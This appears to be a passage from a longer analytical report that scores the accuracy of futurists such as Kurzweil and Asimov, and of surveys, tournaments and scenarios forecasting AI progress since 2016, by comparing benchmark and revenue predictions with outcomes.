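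Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. Others suspect he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039 could test these views, but the score should rise with time even if his timing has no pattern, because most of the predictions stay true once they come true. It can also rise for reasons he never mentioned. He predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, which was false in 2019 but true for part of 2020 because of the pandemic.

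### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists in general

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and an unusually bold one. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the genre's "Big Three", a reputation based on entertaining stories rather than accurate forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction for predictions and ignored their fiction. It rated each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and graded its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

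About half of Asimov's predictions were right, and Clarke had a similar success rate. About 35% of Heinlein's were right, and some of his correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would have invented time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have found one, so one of the two was sure to be right.

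*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky called their record fine. He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He wanted to know whether such claims about the distant future deserve attention.

Luu started instead from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one with enough checkable predictions had a poor record. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. Dixon could get a trend right but its consequences wrong. He correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

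Although these results sound contradictory, both could be right for the people they cover, because the two samples have nobody in common. Luu also accepts that the three writers would do much better than the futurists on his list, even under stricter scoring.

Luu's stricter scoring explains part of the remaining difference. Karnofsky left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his calculation, whereas Luu counts a near miss as a miss. If a writer made 100 predictions, of which 40 were right, 20 were near misses and 40 were wrong, Karnofsky's method would give 40 out of 80, or 50%, and Luu's would give 40%. Luu also doesn't score statements that something "may well" happen, because they can't be wrong. Arb had marked some of these as right.

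Excluding predictions in which futurists admitted uncertainty is sensible for scoring, but it leaves out counterexamples to Luu's criticism that they are too certain. Stated probabilities would solve this by letting a scorer check the futurists' calibration, but almost none of them gave any.

Karnofsky and Luu also differ over how much credit forecasters deserve for making difficult predictions. People often excuse a low hit rate by saying that bold predictions are harder, and Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov because his correct predictions seemed detailed and hard to guess. Luu replies that boldness doesn't excuse Kurzweil's low hit rate, because his few correct predictions were mostly dull ones, such as that the world economy would not collapse and that more people would use cochlear implants.

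Neither Karnofsky's assessment nor Luu's has a proper baseline. Karnofsky acknowledges that calling a score "fine" is a judgment call. Luu contrasts the futurists with more accurate forecasters, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right about 50% of the time, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled bets. But Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead in his own industry, and Caplan wins by waiting for other people to offer him bad bets, so neither was attempting the kind of long-range prediction that Asimov made.

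Luu attributes the difference to accurate forecasters knowing their subject in depth, while futurists apply one or two big ideas to everything. This explanation favours experts over enthusiasts, but Kaku's record complicates it. He interviewed more than 150 scientists for his 1997 book *Visions* and presented it as their emerging consensus. If that is accurate, the 3% score partly measures the scientists' accuracy. However, Luu stopped scoring around the middle of the book, and Kaku may have selected the scientists' boldest ideas, so the score is only weak evidence against expert forecasts.

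Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts should be more accurate than the old predictions because researchers now spend thousands of hours on them, weigh counterarguments and state probabilities. Luu answers that a probability adds nothing if the model behind it depends on a guess. His example is a report that Karnofsky relied on, in which the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. A reader defended the report by pointing out that the low and high figures assume enormously different computing prices. Luu had also misstated the model's sensitivity in an earlier version of his critique, and corrected it when readers noticed. The old records can't settle the disagreement, because Asimov and Heinlein never used these methods.

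### Professional forecasts from the same era

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the 20th century. In a 2002 review, Richard Albright found that fewer than half of these forecasts were correct, although about 80% of those in computing and communications were.

Kahn and Wiener's overall hit rate was about the same as Asimov's, but they had called the innovations "very likely". If that means a probability of 80% or more, they were badly overconfident. Nobody has matched the two sets of predictions for difficulty, so the similar hit rates don't show that a novelist forecasts as well as a think-tank analyst.

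The strong result in computing is more informative. Steady improvements in chips gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate, which they lacked in most other fields. One reader saw a similar pattern in Kurzweil's predictions. His predictions about software, such as speech recognition and translation, held up better than those about hardware and biology. This is mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI by extrapolating computing power, though predicting that computers will keep getting faster is much easier than predicting the year they will match people.

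Karnofsky also cites two academic reviews of other technology forecasts, which found overall accuracy of 76% and 37%, but says both figures are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were. Political forecasts seem to fail sooner. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Luu suggests that technology can be easier to forecast because many questions are only about whether a trend will continue.

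### Nanotechnology, life extension and the communities

These scores are all for individual forecasters, while the question for AI timelines is how well communities forecast. Some of Kurzweil's clearest misses were about molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) and life extension, two of the Extropians' favourite subjects. He expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material for computing by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon.

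In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within 10 years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. He based this on the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually. Luu points out that the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, so the predicted wait had grown from 10 years to 13.

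These anecdotes about one prominent member don't show how accurate the Extropians, or life-extension enthusiasts in general, were. Other members may have expected the same things later or not at all. A fair score for the community would have to include every dated forecast in its surviving e-mails and magazines, including those by little-known members. Even that would miss members who had doubts but kept quiet.

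Extracting and scoring predictions would be tedious, but language models may make it practical. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In a pilot, Spicer had a model extract and score predictions from a single article by Asimov and compared the results with Arb's. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had identified and gave 7 of them the same score. Its scores were generally harsher than Arb's. Ten predictions from one author are far too few to show that the method works, and Arb's own scores could be wrong. A model could at least apply the same scoring rule to every forecaster, which human volunteers find difficult.

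### Which forecasters people remember

Accurate forecasters tend to become famous, as do a few who are spectacularly wrong. People still commonly cite Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s as a warning against pessimism. Forecasters whose predictions were dull or slightly off are mostly forgotten, so the examples that come to mind are weak evidence of how accurate forecasters usually are.

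Luck alone will produce some impressive records. If 1,000 people each make ten predictions with a 50% chance of coming true, about one of them will get all ten right and about ten more will get nine. Anyone who meets only these eleven will think they are skilled. One person's successes can also mislead when seen alone. As Luu observes, a futurist who makes 500 predictions with 4% accuracy still has 20 successes to advertise.

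Self-assessment adds to the problem, though not always. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist who accepts Kurzweil's 86% as broadly sound reports a similar review of forecasts made in the 1990s about 2025. The futurist rated 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%. Yegge, by contrast, gave himself a lower mark than Luu gave him.

Luu acknowledges that his comparison has the same selection problem, because he chose the accurate forecasters from memory. He defends choosing Yegge by saying that Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him. This is the right kind of check, since past luck doesn't make later predictions more accurate.

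Using Wikipedia's list of futurists avoids selecting people for accuracy but still selects them for fame. Publishers and television producers prefer striking predictions, which are less likely to come true. Famous futurists could therefore have worse records than ordinary members of the same communities.

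## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been since 2016

Forecasts of AI since 2016 are easier to score than Kurzweil's because most of them name a test, a deadline and a number. Kurzweil's assessors had to decide for themselves what counted as a ring-sized computer. Many of the newer forecasts concern benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. The track records are short and none includes an outcome for AGI, so they mostly test whether people can predict AI a few years ahead.

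### AI researchers' milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Their forecasts were fairly accurate at first. Asterisk found that their errors were evenly split between too early and too late, and that only one outcome fell outside the range between the years by which they gave a milestone a 10% and a 90% chance of being reached. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by the time of Asterisk's assessment, but it hadn't.

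AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with new respondents, and the forecasts were much less accurate. By 2023, nine milestones had been reached before the median date and none after it. Eight of the nine were reached before the year by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance of happening. Some had been reached before the survey. For example, a program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median respondent expected AI to play that well in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

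The score of nine to nil makes the forecasts look worse than it should, because none of the 2022 median dates fell before 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The eight very early arrivals are better evidence. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive before their 10% years.

Asterisk suggests that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable and would have chosen the same wait in any year. Its tables support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. Someone who always answers "six years" will seem accurate if the event happens six years later, but not if asked again just before it happens. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone date moved three years later between them, which is about halfway between keeping the same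 date and keeping the same wait. Respondents in 2022 also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

The results also depend on which milestones judges count as reached. Asterisk counts two (transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video) as reached when it scores the 2016 forecasts, but not when it scores those from 2022. If neither counted as reached, the errors in the 2016 forecasts would tend towards predicting milestones too early.

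Researchers' forecasts for simple Python programming were more clearly wrong. Their median date for when AI could do it was 2026 in the first survey. For the 2022 survey, Asterisk gives 2025 and 80,000 Hours gives about 2027, and in 2023 researchers expected it in 2025. Asterisk's judges thought AI had managed this in 2021, while 80,000 Hours puts it in 2023 or 2024. By either account, the forecasts in all three surveys were too late, and by the judges' date, AI could already do this before the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

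The good result for 2016 also depends on when Asterisk checked it. The researchers had forecast that AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, by 2051 and prove theorems publishable in leading journals by 2066. By 2022 researchers had moved these dates to 2027 and 2037. Neither milestone counted in 2023, because AI had reached neither. According to OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, its model has now helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If independent mathematicians agree that it can prove publishable theorems by itself, the 2016 forecast was about 40 years too late. A distant forecast affects the score only once AI reaches the milestone early, so the researchers may look more pessimistic as it passes more milestones.

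### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

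| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The results don't show whether knowledge or enthusiasm helped the experts do better, because the experts also had closer ties to effective altruism.

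The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had seen a similar pattern in forecasts from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated progress on MATH and similar benchmarks. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The researchers seem to have learned from benchmark results, which provide the feedback that Sotala thought forecasters of human-level AI lacked.

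Superforecasters may have underestimated AI progress partly because they expected little growth in spending on training. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives their forecasts as 6% to 11% a year, compared with 6% to 20% from the tournament's experts and 34% to 91% from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Over five years, growth of 11% multiplies spending by 1.7 and growth of 34% multiplies it by 4.3. Forecasters could understand how spending affects capability and still predict slow progress because they underestimated spending. The experts also underestimated it, but by less.

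Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. Machines actually captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 60 and 32 times the actual amount.

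Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This optimism made their forecasts more accurate in AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. Tichy had found the same tendency among Austrian specialists. The four AI results are therefore weak evidence that AI experts can tell fast progress from slow, because a group that is always optimistic about its own field would have produced the same results.

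Across all 38 questions, the accuracy of the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both rules did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

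Accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of existential risk were all close to zero. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, however, and noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that reflects skill rather than luck. If reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 will look like 0.14. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament could have missed a modest link. Still, neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

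More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### LEAP's first outcomes

LEAP's best-known benchmark forecast concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* gives 6% for the public. OpenAI now claims a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, so AI seems to have saturated the benchmark four years before that deadline.

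LEAP asked only about Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark and explicitly excluded Tier 4. The median expert expected a score of 75%, while 23% of experts had a median forecast of at least 90%, which counted as saturation. An expert who gave saturation a 45% chance would not be in that 23%. If AI does saturate the benchmark, more than three-quarters of the experts will have had medians that were too low, but some of them will have thought saturation nearly as likely as not.

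A model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should do well on easier ones, but wrong official answers could lower its score. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced corrections to 123 problems in those tiers and the removal of another five. Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch changes the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute should have models tested on the original set from April 2025. That set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so if more than 30 of them have wrong official answers, even a model that solved every problem correctly would score below 90%. If a test on the original set isn't possible, at least three outside experts can settle the question. The forecast isn't due until January 2031.

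LEAP's experts have clearly underestimated AI progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult coding problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems out of only 15. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58% could plausibly get that score. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because it was for the highest score achieved, whether or not luck contributed.

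LEAP also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That exceeded the public's median and nearly matched the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. The experts' median implied that task length would double about every seven months, roughly half the rate suggested by METR's autumn figures.

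A forecast for 2030 can be settled in 2026 only if progress has already exceeded it. Forecasts that were too high will take longer to prove wrong, so these early results may make LEAP's panellists look more pessimistic than their full record will. Too few LEAP questions have outcomes to rank its groups by accuracy.

### Forecasts from people who expect AGI soon

The best test of an enthusiast group's forecasts is a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 respondents, most of whom found the survey through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, while the academic researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for the same definition. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.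 Epoch wrote the review with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so the organisers helped to grade their own survey, but most of the outcomes are publicly available numbers.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
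| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

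These forecasts were more accurate than one would expect from people who supposedly overestimate AI. They were too high on one benchmark, too low on two and almost exact on the other two. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 81% of these ranges contained the answer across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. Only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges, and everyone was predicting the same few events, so the 81% figure is less impressive than it would be over hundreds of separate questions.

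The survey's accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While people were answering, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the outcome, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Combining the two groups gave a nearly perfect forecast. Metaculus users initially overestimated the score by more. In an early copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 52% to 78%, above the actual score. A later estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%, but by then they may have seen most of the year's results.

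The AI Digest respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. A Brier score averages the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. These forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The outcomes also depended on OpenAI's judgment of its own models.

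In this survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group scored slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference. This comparison is more direct than any between communities because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. However, it covers only one year, and most of the later group still expected HLMI by 2040.

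On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one survey participant reviewed the forecasts they had registered on 13 December 2024 and found them somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. This is a self-assessment, but the survey organisers supplied the outcomes.

Metaculus has a longer record than any of these surveys. Asterisk cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. He compared the community's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from past frequency alone. If something has happened *s* times in *n* opportunities, the rule gives

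(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The community beat this rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The AI advantage was therefore about 70% as big as the overall one, although Asterisk describes it as about half. The site's AI questions may be harder than its others, or its users may know less about AI than about politics. Either way, its forecasts are informative about near-term AI, but 56 short-run questions provide little evidence about the accuracy of its AGI date.

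### The *AI 2027* authors' own grades

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the results depend on the methods they chose. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep these from dominating. This gave between 0.58 and 0.66, which is less flattering than the simple average of all 15 (0.75) or the median (0.84). METR's measure of the length of coding tasks could be graded against two standards. It was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.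 A strict scorer would use the graph, because that is what readers saw.

Their results on individual measures resemble AI Digest's. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, rather than in June as predicted. In a later reply on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading and that valuation was now about on track. A newer grade would therefore be higher on those two measures.

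The authors considered most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but such predictions are easier to meet. For example, they wrote that developers would update their models "frequently", and a reader objected that they never said how often. They admit that their passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now put the lead at two months at most.

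*AI 2027* described one detailed scenario, so a pace of 0.65 doesn't mean that its authors' forecasts were 35% wrong. The scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Dividing the time from April 2025 to those milestones by 0.65 moves them to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted range is mid-2028 to mid-2030. They also report that their timelines lengthened during 2025, which is some evidence against the claim that enthusiasts only move their dates earlier.

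Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021, called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right and lists a few errors. American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, well before he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. The forecast is impressive, but the praise comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*, and people remember the 2021 post because it did well. Nobody has scored it alongside the other forecasts that members of the same community wrote that year.

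### Failed early dates and sceptics

Some predictions that advanced AI would arrive early have already failed. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He didn't specify a test, but at the end of that year the best models still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. They also failed most FrontierMath problems, though this is weaker evidence against his prediction because nearly all humans would too.

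Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027, a forecast that can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and called it unfortunate that Anthropic had not made more precise predictions about the steps before it. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the result will favor the 6% forecast over a 50% forecast by a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9. If it does arrive, the result will favor the 50% forecast by a ratio of more than eight. One missed date is therefore modest evidence against people who gave early arrival an even chance, but strong evidence against anyone who was nearly certain.

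80,000 Hours thinks AI company leaders have been the most accurate group about recent progress, although they have a history of being too optimistic. Both can be true, because a leader can correctly expect next year's model to be much better and still underestimate how much more progress is needed after that.

Sceptics' records are harder to score because sceptics mostly predict that something won't happen. If AGI arrives in the twentieth year, someone who says every January that it won't arrive that year will have been right 19 times out of 20 without having any idea when it would come. Mitchell Kapor's bet against Kurzweil is a better test, but it won't be settled until 2029. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written against *AI 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. Readers will probably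 disagree about whether either prediction came true.

Some people who expect AGI to arrive late don't expect slow benchmark progress. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. High scores therefore don't refute his view, though they do count against the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold.

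### How many tests there have been

Experts in the 2022 tournament gave each of the four AI outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in the same kind of AI system. If that improvement was effectively one event, the evidence favours the experts' forecasts by closer to 3 to 1.

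Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. If forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.7, the five benchmarks would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones under the formula for effective sample size. The actual correlation may be lower, since in 2025 the forecasters guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, which wouldn't happen if a single surprise had caused every error.

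Some of these track records also cover the same benchmarks. MATH appears in both Steinhardt's forecasts and the tournament, SWE-bench Verified in both the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027*, and FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey, LEAP and Metaculus. A tally of every time a group underestimated AI would therefore count some surprises more than once. Forecasts from different years are more useful, especially if they include years when progress was slower than people expected.

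### Benchmarks and the economy

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. RE-Bench was designed to measure AI's ability to do AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks give clear feedback and rarely run in parallel, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools. *AI 2027* came out before this result, and the AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. In the scenario, AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, which is more favourable to the scenario, but this estimate has a wide range and measures something slightly different.

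Even a perfect benchmark of AI capability would test only part of a forecast of economic change, because the forecast also depends on how AI would affect the economy. Suppose two people both raise their probability of highly capable AI by 2030 from 30% to 60%. One thinks such AI would have a 70% chance of transforming the economy, and the other thinks 10%. If nothing else could transform the economy, the first person's forecast of transformation rises from 21% to 42% and the second's from 3% to 6%. The gap between their economic forecasts doubles from 18 to 36 percentage points, even though they changed their forecasts of AI capability by the same amount.

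Revenue is closer to what economists care about, and even the AI Digest respondents' revenue forecasts were too low by almost half. Epoch AI sees this as a counterexample to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. The result supports the view that AI would spread quickly, but the $30.4 billion in revenue is only about a tenth of one per cent of American output. Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain.

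Wrong forecasts about unemployment will be harder to explain away. The unemployment rate Amodei warned of was far above the forecasts of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, and the American government will publish the actual rate every month until 2030.
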